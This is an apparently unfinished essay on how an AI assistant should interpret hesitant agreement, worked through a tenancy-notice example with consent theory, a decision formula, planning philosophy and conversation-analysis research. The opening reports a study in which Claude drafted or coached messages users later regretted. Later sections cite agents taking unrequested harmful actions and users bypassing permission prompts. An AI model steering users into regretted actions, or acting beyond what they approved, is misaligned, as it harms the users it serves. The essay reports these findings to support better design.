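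Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found distorted actions in 0.018 percent of conversations, or about one in 5,500. In a typical group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, exes and relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers think the true rate is probably higher, because they could detect regret only when users returned to the same conversation to express it.

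In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that the user had already taken a distorted action. Users seem to have liked being told what to do at first, but not after they had acted on it. A developer who judges an assistant by users' immediate approval could therefore miss agreements that users later regret.

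This is a good reason to doubt some agreements with an assistant's proposals, but Sharma and colleagues didn't measure hesitation. Users who relied heavily on Claude's scripts often accepted them with "perfect" or "I'll send this". If those enthusiastic users are typical of the ones who later had regrets, an assistant that questioned only hedged answers would miss most of the agreements that users come to regret. Many of these users had also sought instructions, and the researchers stress that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself.

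### Agreeing to something unwanted

People often knowingly agree to things they don't want. They go to the dentist, lend money to a brother, or move out of a flat they love for a job in another city. If reluctance ruled out consent, they couldn't consent to any of this.

In their research on women's sexual experiences, Peterson and Muehlenhard (2007) argued that a person can consent to sex they don't want and can want sex without consenting to it. Earlier researchers had often treated unwanted sex and nonconsensual sex as the same thing. Peterson and Muehlenhard also treated wanting as a matter of degree, with reasons for and against, and distinguished wanting an act from wanting its consequences. The same distinctions apply to the lease. A user may dread giving notice but look forward to the new place, and may agree to give notice despite the dread. Another user may long to leave but not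 have agreed to anything.

Attitudinal theorists accept this. Bolinger notes that none of them equates consent with desiring the act, and Westen explicitly counts as consent a choice that a person would never make under better circumstances. So the objection defeats the view that the user has to be happy about the move, but not the demand that the user make the agreement clear, since a reluctant answer can be clear. "I hate this, but yes, send it" is better evidence of consent than a cheerful "sounds good!" from someone who skimmed the message.

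The assistant should ask only for permission to act, as in "Shall I send the notice on the 30th?" If it asks "Are you sure you want to move?", the user may go over their feelings again, which can't settle whether they have agreed. If the user answers the first question with "yes, unfortunately", the assistant should send the notice without asking about the "unfortunately".

### Where sex and medicine are poor guides

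The strictest rules about consent protect people's bodies from other people. In sex and elective surgery, a partner or surgeon who isn't sure of the answer can stop, and stopping usually leaves the person no worse off. But if an assistant holds back a user's notice to end a tenancy while it waits for a clearer yes, the delay may cost the user an extra month's rent on a flat they have already left. An assistant that holds the notice has to tell the user. Otherwise, a user who thought they had agreed will learn that it wasn't sent when the next rent bill arrives.

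Medical consent is also too slow for errands. A patient might sign a form before an operation a few times in a lifetime, with someone there to explain it, and agreeing to an operation on one knee doesn't cover the other. A house move involves dozens of small steps, and people use an assistant largely to avoid deciding each one. Westen describes a looser kind of consent that suits errands better. The law may treat agreement to one thing as agreement to whatever normally comes with it. For example, an amateur hockey player who steps onto the ice may have accepted being cross-checked, even though it is a foul. An assistant could treat a user's clear agreement to move out as agreement to a final meter reading.

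Errands also involve outsiders who can't tell what the user is thinking. When a patient says yes without meaning it, the doctor and the patient can sort it out between themselves. But the landlord sees only a valid-looking notice and may already have promised the flat to someone else. Under the rules on apparent authority that Rida describes, the user could be bound by a notice they never inwardly agreed to, and might have to move out even though Hurd would say they had not consented.

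## The case for asking again only when the stakes are high

An assistant that follows this view acts on "I guess so, yeah" when a misreading would do the user little harm, and asks again when it would do a lot. It labels the user's photos of the old flat and books movers the user can cancel, but it checks before sending the notice. Dougherty's duty to investigate likewise depends on the stakes. Medical ethicists have argued over a related idea since the 1980s, and the computer scientist Eric Horvitz worked out a version for software in 1999.

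### The sliding scale in medicine

Doctors have to judge whether patients are competent to decide, because a competent patient may refuse even life-saving treatment. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that the riskier a choice is compared with the alternatives, the stronger the evidence of competence a doctor should require. A patient who agrees to a lumbar puncture for suspected meningitis needs to show very little evidence of competence, because going without the test is far more dangerous, while a patient who refuses to have an inflamed appendix removed needs to show a great deal.

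Buchanan and Brock want to let people run their own lives while protecting them from choices they are not competent to make. A low standard of competence for every decision would let a delirious patient die of appendicitis, while a high one would stop many people with mild dementia from making simple decisions they can make well.

On this sliding scale, the same patient can be competent to accept an operation but not to refuse it. Mark Wicclair objected to this in "Patient Decision-Making Capacity and Risk" (1991). Doctors assess the risk, and they will usually think the treatment they recommended is safer. The scale therefore lets a doctor, or any other adviser, accept agreement easily and question people's competence only when they reject the advice.

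Defenders of the scale reply that the doctor is testing the patient's reasoning, not the choice itself. A patient who understands what a burst appendix does and still refuses surgery has met the higher standard, and the doctor has to accept the refusal. They add that any standard, even a fixed one, has to balance the risk of overriding competent people against the risk of abandoning incompetent ones. This is a fair answer to the charge that the scale simply overrules patients, but doctors still direct most of their questions at patients who disagree with them.

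Wicclair's objection also applies to an assistant that judges risk as a doctor does. In the lease case, the assistant proposed the notice, so it would think the user had chosen well by agreeing and would accept the hesitant yes. Oddly, it would ask again only if the user had answered "I'd rather not, I guess". To avoid this, a developer can measure the stakes by what the user would lose if the assistant had misread the answer, whether that answer was yes or no, and not by whether the assistant thinks the choice is wise.

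An assistant also does much less to the user than a doctor can do to a patient. Someone else decides for a patient whom a doctor finds incompetent, but a user still decides after the assistant asks about the notice, and loses only a little time and perhaps some patience.

### When a question is worth asking

To decide whether to ask, the assistant needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the user would object on reflection;
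- q, the chance that asking reveals the objection;
- L, the loss from acting wrongly;
- c, the cost of asking.

If the assistant acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks first, the user bears the cost c whatever happens. Sometimes the user would object but the question fails to bring the objection out, which adds an expected loss of p × (1 − q) × L. Asking is better when c + p(1 − q)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

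**Ask if p × q × L > c.**

Suppose the user answers "I guess so" to both a proposed photo label and the lease notice. The numbers below are illustrative, and one unit is the nuisance of one short question.

| | Photo label | Lease notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the user would object (p) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance that asking reveals it (q) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Loss from acting wrongly (L) | 2 | 500 |
| Value of asking (p × q × L) | 0.4 | 100 |
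| Cost of asking (c) | 1 | 1 |
| What the assistant does | Acts | Asks |

The gap is so wide that the estimates could be badly wrong without changing either result. Even if only one user in a hundred would object to the notice, asking would have a benefit of 4 units and a burden of 1.

That also means the hedge matters less than one might expect. How much it changes p depends on how well hedges indicate willingness. Suppose that after a plain "yes", the chance of an objection is 2 percent instead of 25. Asking about the notice is still worth 8 units, so the assistant should confirm it however sure the user sounds, and the photo label isn't worth a question either way. With these numbers, a question is worth asking after a hesitant yes if L is above 5, and after a plain yes if L is above 62.5, so the hedge changes the decision only between those values. A non-refundable deposit for the movers,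 with a loss of 40, falls in that range, so the assistant should ask about it after "I guess so" and pay it after "yes".

The assistant can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop asking. Once the user has answered a clear question about the notice, an objection is less likely, and repeating the question will probably not uncover one. If p drops to 0.01 and q to 0.1, the benefit of asking again is half a unit and the downside is at least one.

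Small decisions can add up. If the assistant makes 20 minor choices, each with a one-in-four chance that the user would object and a loss of 2 if they do, the expected loss is 10. No single choice justifies a question, but the whole list might justify one. That question would take longer to read than a question about one label, but much less time than 20 separate questions. The user might also overlook an item on the list.

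L is often the hardest quantity to estimate, because the assistant may not know what matters to the user. A wrong photo label is trivial in a private album, but in an album shared with colleagues it could reveal a relationship or an illness. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a similar case from OpenAI's current guidance. A user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues.

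Horvitz set out the general method in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), a paper on software in which either the user or the program can take the next step. His example was LookOut, a program that scanned a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in the middle, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high. Horvitz calculated the two cut-off points from the benefits and harms of acting, asking and doing nothing. The formula above is a simpler version of this calculation that assumes the assistant will act unless it asks.

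Horvitz also recommended that a program do less when it is less certain. If LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it could still show the right part of the calendar. Similarly, an assistant with only a hesitant yes can draft the notice and find the landlord's address without sending anything.

### How an undo option lowers the stakes

A wrong photo label does so little harm because the user can retype it. Suppose the landlord also let tenants withdraw a notice within a week, with a loss of 1 unit, and that a user who didn't want to leave would catch the mistake in time nine times out of ten. The expected loss from a mistaken notice would fall from 500 to 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 1, or about 51, and the value of asking would fall from 100 to about 10.

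The assistant should still ask, because skipping the question would be better only if the user caught the mistake more than 99 percent of the time. An undo option is therefore a good substitute for asking only if the user almost always notices the mistake in time. The assistant can help by telling the user what it has done and how long they have to reverse it.

In the actual lease case, the user can cancel the notice only before it is sent, so the assistant can schedule it without asking but should ask before sending it. It should ask a few days ahead, because a user who misses the message might owe another month's rent. If that rent is worth 100 units and the user has a one-in-ten chance of missing the message, the expected loss from asking rises from 1 unit to 11, still far less than 100.

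AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), an article by a consultancy, also recommends sorting an agent's actions by stakes and reversibility. For a house move, the result might look like this:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Act and offer an undo (label a photo) | Act and list it in a digest the user reads later (book cancellable movers) |
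| **Irreversible** | Follow a rule (tell the neighbours the moving date) | Ask a person (send the notice) |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which has since been revised several times, told the model to identify actions that are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. It called for extra care with actions that can be hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file (OpenAI, 2025).

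Human agency is one of the five values in the current version. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked. But Mowshowitz quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgement with its own. He sums up the position as warning people about a bad idea and then letting them go ahead.

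According to Mowshowitz, the model should also check when it expects a person might not endorse their own request on reflection, which is what p measures. KIberblick adds that when something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask instead of deciding silently. In one example, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. The change makes it more likely that the user would object, and money sent to a fraudster is hard to get back.

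Neither of these writers gives the lease notice as an example, but it is costly and, after "I guess so", arguably unclear. The current guidance therefore seems to call for a question. However, the guidance describes what OpenAI wants, and KIberblick quotes the company's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

Users have some say over how often the assistant checks. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a principle that the assistant should minimise irreversible actions and tell the user about them. Mowshowitz notes with regret that the October 2026 version moved the principle on side effects from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, which users can. Under the formula, the change makes some sense because users know better than OpenAI how much a question bothers them. But a user who is sick of questions about photo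 labels might turn off all confirmations, including the one for the lease.

Letting users set limits for different kinds of action would be safer. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes OpenAI's version of this for dots, its always-on agents. Users set custom rules for what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check runs before it acts. A user could, for example, allow any booking they can cancel for free but require the agent to ask before ending a contract.

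Anthropic's constitution supports much the same conclusion. An unofficial *Glossary* of its terms describes the decisions that autonomy protects as "informed", which is another reason for the assistant to mention that the landlord can refuse a withdrawal. The constitution acknowledges that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long tasks, and suggests that Claude keep working where it can and make its choices clear and reversible. It calls for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. This matches the formula, with c as the waiting time and L as the damage from the action.

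### Approval fatigue

A question protects the user only if they read it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. To address this, Anthropic built auto mode, which uses classifiers to judge the agent's actions instead of asking the user each time.

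Anthropic later announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that most of its subscribers would get this mode by default. According to newer company figures in a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, users approved 97 percent of permission requests. The report also says 62 percent of users had at some point avoided these requests by switching to a mode that bypasses permissions or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands.

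Most of the commands may have been fine, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and halfway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers stopped it, while auto mode stopped 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

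The testers had less to lose than someone whose home is at stake, and "give notice on your flat" is easier to understand than a shell command, so a user would probably do better than 13.6 percent on a question about the lease. The decline over a session is more worrying, because a move could easily involve 50 requests.

In the formula, approval fatigue lowers q. If a tired user catches only 5 percent of the notices they don't want, asking is still worth about 6 units, so the assistant should ask, but 19 out of 20 unwanted notices will go out anyway. Asking rarely helps high-stakes questions work, because trivial questions take time to answer and can also lower q. If a run of questions about photo labels lowers q for the notice from 0.8 to 0.7, the user loses 12.5 units, more than those questions could have saved.

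People also seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole plan than a single request. When Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for single requests. Some of them may only have wanted to adjust the plan, but they would still have had to look at it. An assistant helping with a move could put the notice, the movers and the utilities into one plan with dates, then ask once more before the notice goes out.

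An assistant may still need to ask the user about some actions, even though harmful actions were less common in auto mode than with manual approval. In sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, serious harmful actions that the user hadn't clearly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But while a classifier can recognise that a command would delete a company's database without knowing how the programmer feels, it can't tell from a lease notice whether the user wants to leave.

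### Predicting permission from past choices

An assistant could also try to predict the user's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied this for personal data, such as whether an agent may pass a user's details to a travel booking tool. They asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide what it could share in scenarios about health, finance, entertainment and other subjects. Each person's choices tended to be consistent within a context and often matched other participants' choices.

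The researchers then built a model that predicts a person's decisions from that person's earlier choices and those of similar people. Its predictions were right 85.1 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4 percent when the model made only high-confidence predictions, which left some decisions unpredicted. With no record of the person's choices, accuracy was 66.9 percent, and a history of one to four queries improved this by 10.8 percent.

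For small matters, a confident prediction that the user would agree may be good enough. Suppose the user would have refused in 5.6 percent of the cases where the assistant confidently predicted permission. If sharing a phone number with the movers by mistake would mean a loss of 3 units for the user, asking is worth only 0.13 units, so the assistant should rely on the prediction. If the loss would be 500 units, asking is worth about 22, and the assistant should check.

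Predicting also comes close to treating a forecast of the user's choice as a choice already made, which OpenAI forbids. A user who typed "I guess so" about a lease hasn't even decided to delegate, unlike one who has told the assistant to share contact details as it thinks best. KIberblick reports two further rules in the Model Spec that would limit prediction. The model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and it shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user says so.

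Wu and colleagues studied access to data and excluded actions in the world, which they think need separate treatment. Their participants also judged imagined scenarios, so nobody lost anything by answering carelessly. Even if the method worked as well for actions, an assistant would usually have no similar earlier choice from which to predict the user's decision about the lease, because most people end a tenancy only a few times in their lives.

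## The case for acting on the yes while keeping it open to revision

People often make agreements that bind for now but stay open to review. Someone who agrees to host dinner on Saturday has to shop on Friday, but can still cancel if the oven breaks. The assistant could treat "I guess so, yeah" to the lease notice the same way, acting on it and reopening the question only if something triggers a review. This idea comes mainly from the philosophy of planning and from long medical studies, so applying it to a hesitant yes is an inference.

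### Why plans resist reconsideration

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future when they could decide at the time. One reason is that thinking takes time, so it helps to do some in advance. The other is that people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. If you intend to fly home on Sunday, your spouse can plan to meet you, and you can rule out whatever clashes with the flight. This doesn't work if you keep reconsidering whether to fly. Bratman therefore thinks people should normally not reconsider their plans, although plans are "not irrevocable".

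Reconsidering takes more work as a plan grows. Once the user has booked movers and arranged to cut off the gas, rethinking the move also means deciding what to do about the movers and the gas. It can also disrupt other people's plans. Bratman points out that you are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who rarely rethinks such arrangements, and a new landlord has the same reason to prefer a tenant who sticks to a move-in date.

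If you learn that your plan is impossible, you have to think again, and if you learn of another reason in its favour, you normally don't. Other facts fall between these two and might justify another look. Bratman calls them prima facie triggers. Suppose you have chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and on the way you hear that a string quartet is also playing. You should reconsider only if you would change your mind and the gain would outweigh the trouble of replanning the evening. If the quartet is only slightly more appealing, it can be reasonable to go to the theatre, even though you would have picked the quartet if you hadn't already made a plan.

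Donald Davidson saw an intention more as an interim judgment about what seems best, with no general reason to act on it if that judgment turns out to be wrong. An assistant that followed Davidson would reopen the notice whenever a relevant fact changed, while one that followed Bratman would do so only if the change mattered enough to be worth the user's time.

But Bratman is writing about people who have made up their minds. A user who typed "I guess so" out of politeness may have no plan to protect. The assistant would still stop before sending the notice, but by then it might have made two weeks of arrangements based on a decision the user never made. Each booking would also make it more awkward for a polite user to back out.

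### Second thoughts the user expected

Richard Holton distinguishes reconsidering a decision from revising it. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he describes a resolution, such as one to work this evening, as an intention that a person forms partly to hold out against inclinations they expect to have later. The resolution gives them a reason not to reconsider when the only prompt is a temptation they expected. But someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, may be desperately thirsty after one, and carrying on would be mere stubbornness. People also have grounds to reconsider when circumstances change so much that the intention no longer serves its purpose.

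A user who types "I know I'll get cold feet, but yes" has made something like a resolution, so the assistant shouldn't treat cold feet as new information. But if the user was moving for a job and the job falls through, the move has lost its purpose, and the assistant should mention the notice even if the user hasn't.

"I guess so, yeah" is hardly a resolution, because it doesn't show that the user foresaw any doubts. The case for not reopening the agreement has to rest on a more general habit of not reconsidering without relevant new information. Ginet, in a review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, calls this habit reasonable. Bratman and Holton disagree about how far it extends in a puzzle where someone receives a fortune just for intending to drink a toxin, before the time comes to drink it, but a house move seldom raises that problem.

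*Strength of Will* (2009), a set of Holton's lecture notes, argues that it can be rational not to reconsider a decision, even if you would change your mind if you did, but that it is irrational to reconsider, conclude that you should change course, and then carry on regardless. So an assistant that reopens a decision can't fall back on the original yes if it dislikes the answer, and a careless question can undo an agreement that was good enough to act on. If the assistant asks on the 19th whether the date still suits and the user says "probably not", the agreement from the 10th no longer authorises the notice.

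### How long studies renew consent

Researchers who follow people for years can't describe at the start everything they will do. *Respecting Autonomy Over Time*, an article on long-running biomedical research, points out that a project's aims and its participants' views may change, and that new uses for old data may arise. Many projects ask for broad consent to future research, but the article argues that consent should also be an ongoing process, often called process consent.

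Research studies renew consent at different points. *Handling ethical, legal and social issues in birth cohort studies* describes a study called BiB, whose researchers get fairly broad consent at the start and are expected to get fresh consent when they seek more samples or information. COPSAC researchers need consent again for new studies that the first agreement didn't address. Researchers on CHILD, a study of allergic disease, planned to ask participants again every year for five years. When the participants are children, *Privacy and Ethics in Pediatric Environmental Health Research* recommends repeating the consent process as they mature, and requires new consent from those who reach the legal age during the study.

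Renewing consent need not be a burden. *Re-imagining 'the patient'*, a study of families and genomic medicine, asked for written consent before the first interview and verbal consent at later ones. The researchers kept in touch between interviews but tried not to intrude. *Governing Ethical Tensions in Youth Digital Mental Health Research* favours going back to participants selectively, for instance when the use of their data changes, and warns of consent fatigue. A research midwife interviewed for *Clinicians' views and experiences of offering two alternative consent pathways* went much further and thought that every contact with a family reaffirmed its consent to the trial.

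An assistant should ask again when it wants to do something the first agreement didn't cover, as some researchers do. For example, agreement to give notice doesn't cover sending the user's bank statements to a new landlord. The midwife's approach suits research better than errands. Each interview or blood sample is a new imposition on the participant, largely for other people's benefit, whereas an assistant that books movers is doing something the user wanted. Participants can also usually leave a study with few consequences, but a user who pulls out halfway through a move may lose a deposit or have nowhere to live.

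### When the assistant should return

Put together, these ideas suggest a procedure for the assistant:

1. Act on the parts of the agreement that the user can undo.
2. Record the doubt in the user's own words. "I guess so, yeah" tells a later session more than "user was unsure", provided the assistant's memory keeps it.
3. Tell the user the last point at which they can change the decision.
4. Return to the decision only on a trigger.

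Five kinds of event can serve as triggers:

| Trigger | Reopens the notice | Doesn't reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| A new fact | The new flat won't be ready on time | A second removal firm is also free that day |
| A changed cost | Leaving early now means a large fee | The van costs slightly more |
| An irreversible step | The notice is due to go out in three days | The draft is finished |
| A condition the user stated | The new lease is still unsigned | The new lease is signed early |
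| The user raises it | "I'm having doubts about this move" | "I'll miss this kitchen" |

The passage of time alone is not a reason to ask again. Three weeks after saying yes, the user may feel exactly the same, and "Still happy with the move?" gives them nothing new to think about except that the assistant is asking. CHILD's renewals are yearly, but a child changes a great deal in a year, while a move takes a few weeks. Cooling-off periods in consumer law also run for a fixed time, but they leave it to the buyer to raise the matter.

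Computer scientists have tested how often an agent should reconsider its plans in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes while new ones keep appearing. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani describes experiments by Kinny and Georgeff with agents that reconsidered at every tick, after a fixed number of ticks, or only after finishing the current task. The agents that finished each task before reconsidering did better when the grid changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating partway through, but those that reconsidered at every tick did best when it changed very fast. A house move is closer to the slow grid, since only a few important facts change in a week.

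Cariani expects a rule that triggers reconsideration based on what has changed to do better than any timetable. In an earlier Tileworld experiment, Pollack and Ringuette's agent reconsidered only when another hole was worth more than its current target by a set margin. An assistant could similarly reconsider the choice of movers only if a rival quote is at least £80 lower.

Cariani also argues that checking for a trigger must take much less computation than making the decision again, or there is no point in having triggers. Cariani proposes reconsidering when an alternative looks good enough on some measure the agent can assess with almost no effort. An assistant can easily compare two removal quotes, or the end of one tenancy with the start of the next, but it has no easy way to tell whether the user would be happier staying, so its hunch about that is a poor trigger.

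### The lease in three sessions

Suppose that on the 10th the user agrees to give their landlord notice on the 30th, saying "I guess so, yeah." The assistant drafts the notice, schedules it and writes: "I've set the notice for the 30th. You can cancel it until it goes out. After that, the landlord can refuse to let you withdraw it." This message gives the user a chance to reconsider without asking them a question, and they reply, "ok, as long as the new place is signed by then." The assistant stores both replies word for word.

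On the 19th, the user asks for help booking movers and mentions that they will miss the kitchen. The assistant books a firm that allows free cancellation and doesn't ask whether they still want to go. Then the user forwards an email from the new landlord, who needs two more weeks to get the flat ready. The user would have nowhere to live in between, so the assistant returns to the decision and says, "The new flat will be free two weeks after you leave this one. The notice is still set for the 30th, and you can change that until it goes out." If the user answers, "It's fine, I'll stay with my sister," the assistant changes the movers' date and doesn't bring up the gap again.

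On the 27th, two triggers may apply at once, because the notice is about to go out and the user made it conditional on a signature. If the new lease is unsigned, the assistant writes: "The new lease isn't signed yet, so I'm holding the notice as you asked. If the notice goes out after the 30th, you may owe another month's rent." If the lease is signed, it writes: "The new lease is signed, so the notice can go out on the 30th if you reply 'send'."

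That last message asks the user for permission to send the notice, but doesn't ask them to make the decision again. If it only gave information, the notice would go out even if the user never opened the message, and the assistant can't tell whether a silent user is content or hasn't read it. A user who misses the message could owe another month's rent. To make that less likely, the assistant should explain on the 10th that it will need a reply before sending the notice, and remind the user once on the 30th.

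### Premises and scheduled messages

Two recent proposals for AI assistants would help with this. In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, Jain (2026) suggests that an assistant keep a record of the premises behind a decision and mark each one as draft, contested, committed or rejected. In Jain's example, a physics teacher plans to move a student on to harder material because the student scored 85 percent on drills. The plan depends on the assumption that high scores show understanding, but the student can't explain in class why forces are equal and opposite. The assistant marks the assumption as contested and proposes a short test of whether the student can explain the idea and apply it to a new case.

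Under Jain's rules, a challenge must name the goal, expectation or procedure that is in trouble and offer a way to repair it. "Are you sure about moving?" does neither. The message about the two-week gap names the problem and points to the date as something the user can change. Jain also wants the assistant to weigh each challenge against the burden on the user. He predicts that if the assistant keeps such records, people will reargue fewer old decisions in later sessions, but the paper reports no experiments, so that prediction still needs testing.

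Jain's proposal is stricter than provisional agreement in one respect. It blocks a consequential action while any premise it depends on is uncommitted, unless the person overrides the block. In the lease example, it would sensibly delay the notice until the new landlord signs. But Jain's proposal is meant for experts making decisions that are hard to reverse, and a user who wants to hire a van would soon tire of approving premises.

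In *Proactive AI*, Yang (2026) describes a system that checks every scheduled message against the latest conversation before sending it, and must confirm, change or cancel each one when it falls due. Suppose a user mentions a job interview, and the assistant schedules a good-luck message for the next morning. If the user then says the interview is off, an ordinary timer will still send the message, but Yang's system can cancel it. The system can also schedule a "Reconsider" action, which contains no text and only sets a time to decide whether to write at all. Users can revoke planned contact.

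A "Reconsider" action set for the 27th would suit the lease well. That day, the assistant would look at the lease and the conversation and write whichever message fitted, or drop the matter if the user had called off the move on the 20th. Yang has built a prototype and demonstrates it with the interview conversation. An optional setting requires the system to contact the user after a set period of silence, as soon as its contact rules allow, even if nothing has happened. That may be welcome from an AI companion, but an assistant handling a lease should not use it to bring up the notice.

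### Could the assistant keep reopening the decision?

Almost anything can count as a new fact. After a user hesitantly agrees to move house, average rents might fall by 1 percent, someone might post a bad review of the new neighbourhood, or the forecast for moving day might be rain. If each of these is a reason to reopen the decision, the assistant can nag the user on the grounds that the agreement was provisional. A developer that profits from longer conversations also has a reason to define such triggers broadly.

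Bratman's tests rule out most of these. Rain is unlikely to change the user's mind about moving, and a 1 percent fall in rents wouldn't justify the effort of replanning. But the assistant applies the tests, so it has to guess what would change the user's mind. Thresholds that the user can see and adjust, like the £80 for movers, reduce this guessing.

A limit on attempts helps when the guesses are bad. In the earlier example, each repeated question had a one-in-ten chance of wearing the user down, so a limit of two questions instead of five would cut the risk of a needless postponement from 41 to 19 percent. That is still high, so when the assistant raises the matter again, it should usually offer information and seldom ask a question. It should also reserve one attempt for the irreversible step, because otherwise it might use its last one on a rival van quote before the 27th. Conversations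 that the user starts shouldn't count towards the limit.

A strict limit can do harm if something important happens late. The new landlord might pull out on the 29th, when the assistant has no attempts left. Bratman thinks that people must reconsider a plan when it becomes impossible or when changing it would obviously be worth the trouble, whatever their usual habits. But he conjectured that designers of artificial planners could build in whichever policy works best in the long run, even if it sometimes keeps the machine to a plan that it would obviously do better to drop. That is risky when an assistant is handling someone's housing, because good average results don't help a user who ends up without a home. The limit therefore needs an exception for facts that make the plan impossible or obviously worth changing.

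Other late news is harder to classify. If the current landlord offers a large rent cut on the 29th, the user can still move but might well prefer to stay. The assistant can mention the offer in one sentence, without asking a question, and leave the notice as it is unless the user responds.

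## What hedges and delays reveal about willingness

How much an assistant should worry about "I guess so, yeah" depends on how often people who answer that way would rather not go ahead. The closest evidence comes from recorded conversations and from experiments on whether people do what they say, so applying it to typed replies is an inference.

### How people accept and refuse

Conversation analysts transcribe recordings of everyday talk down to the pauses, breaths and false starts. They have found that people usually accept an invitation at once and in a few words, sometimes before the other person has finished speaking. People who refuse tend to pause, start with "well" or "um", say something appreciative and then give a reason. In one much-cited phone call, Rose invites Bea over for a cup of coffee, and Bea declines without saying "no". She tells Rose that's awfully sweet, that she doesn't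 think she can make it this morning, and that she has to stay near the phone because she is running an ad in the paper.

Analysts call this pattern preference organisation. Accepting an invitation is the "preferred" response and refusing is "dispreferred", but these terms describe how people usually deliver each response, not what they want. Kitzinger and Frith (1999) point out in *Just say no?* that people also give preferred responses to invitations they would rather refuse. So a prompt, cheerful yes doesn't prove a user is willing.

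Listeners use the pattern to anticipate a refusal. Pomerantz (1984) discusses a speaker who asks whether a place has a good cook, hears nothing for 1.7 seconds, and adds "Nothing special?", which lets the other person agree by saying "no". Davidson (1984) studied how people rework invitations and requests after a slow or weak answer. In one example, someone asks a friend to phone a man that night. The friend says "yeah", and after a tiny pause the first speaker says "please", as if the friend hadn't agreed.

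### How long people take to answer

Early research relied mostly on single cases and small collections. Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, measured the timing of 123 acceptances and 72 refusals of requests, offers, invitations, proposals and suggestions in recorded phone calls. The most common gap before the first word was about 250 milliseconds for both, so a short delay was not a reliable sign of refusal. When the researchers counted an audible breath as the start of a response, refusals tended to begin slightly earlier than acceptances, because people often breathe in before refusing.

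Long gaps were more informative. A quarter of the refusals (18) began after about 700 milliseconds, compared with 9 percent of the acceptances (11). Even after a long pause, then, more than a third of the responses were acceptances.

Delay was a better guide to how people phrased their answer. Kendrick and Torreira counted an acceptance as qualified if it depended on something (such as a date or another person's agreement), sounded unenthusiastic, included a phrase like "I think" or "maybe", or was treated by the other person as not good enough. They also separated flat refusals from softer or less direct ones.

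| Response | Number | Most common delay | Began after about 700 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptance | 87 | 275 ms | 2% |
| Qualified acceptance | 36 | 500 ms | 25% |
| Softened or indirect refusal | 54 | 325 ms | 31% |
| Flat refusal | 18 | 50 ms before the other person finished | None after 800 ms |

Nine of the 11 late acceptances were also hedged or conditional, so an assistant that could hear both the delay and the hedge shouldn't count them as two independent signs of reluctance.

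Listeners also judge how willing people are by how long they take to reply. Kendrick and Torreira describe an experiment by Roberts and Francis (2013), who played listeners scripted conversations in which one person agreed to another's request after a gap of 200 to 1,200 milliseconds. Listeners' ratings of how willing the person agreeing was did not change reliably for gaps up to 700 milliseconds, but fell between 700 and 800.

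In *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* (2015), Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson measured what listeners expect before they hear an answer. They took 120 requests, offers, proposals and invitations from Dutch phone calls and added a "yes" or a "no" after a gap of either 300 or 1,000 milliseconds. They played these to 32 people and recorded the N400, an electrical response in the brain that is larger when a word fits its context badly. "No" produced a larger N400 than "yes" after the short gap, but not after the long one.

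Bögels and colleagues had thought that a long silence might make a "yes" surprising, but it only made listeners readier for a refusal. The listeners were overhearing the calls, though, and the researchers suggest that the effects might be stronger in people who are waiting for an answer themselves.

### When people hear a yes as a no

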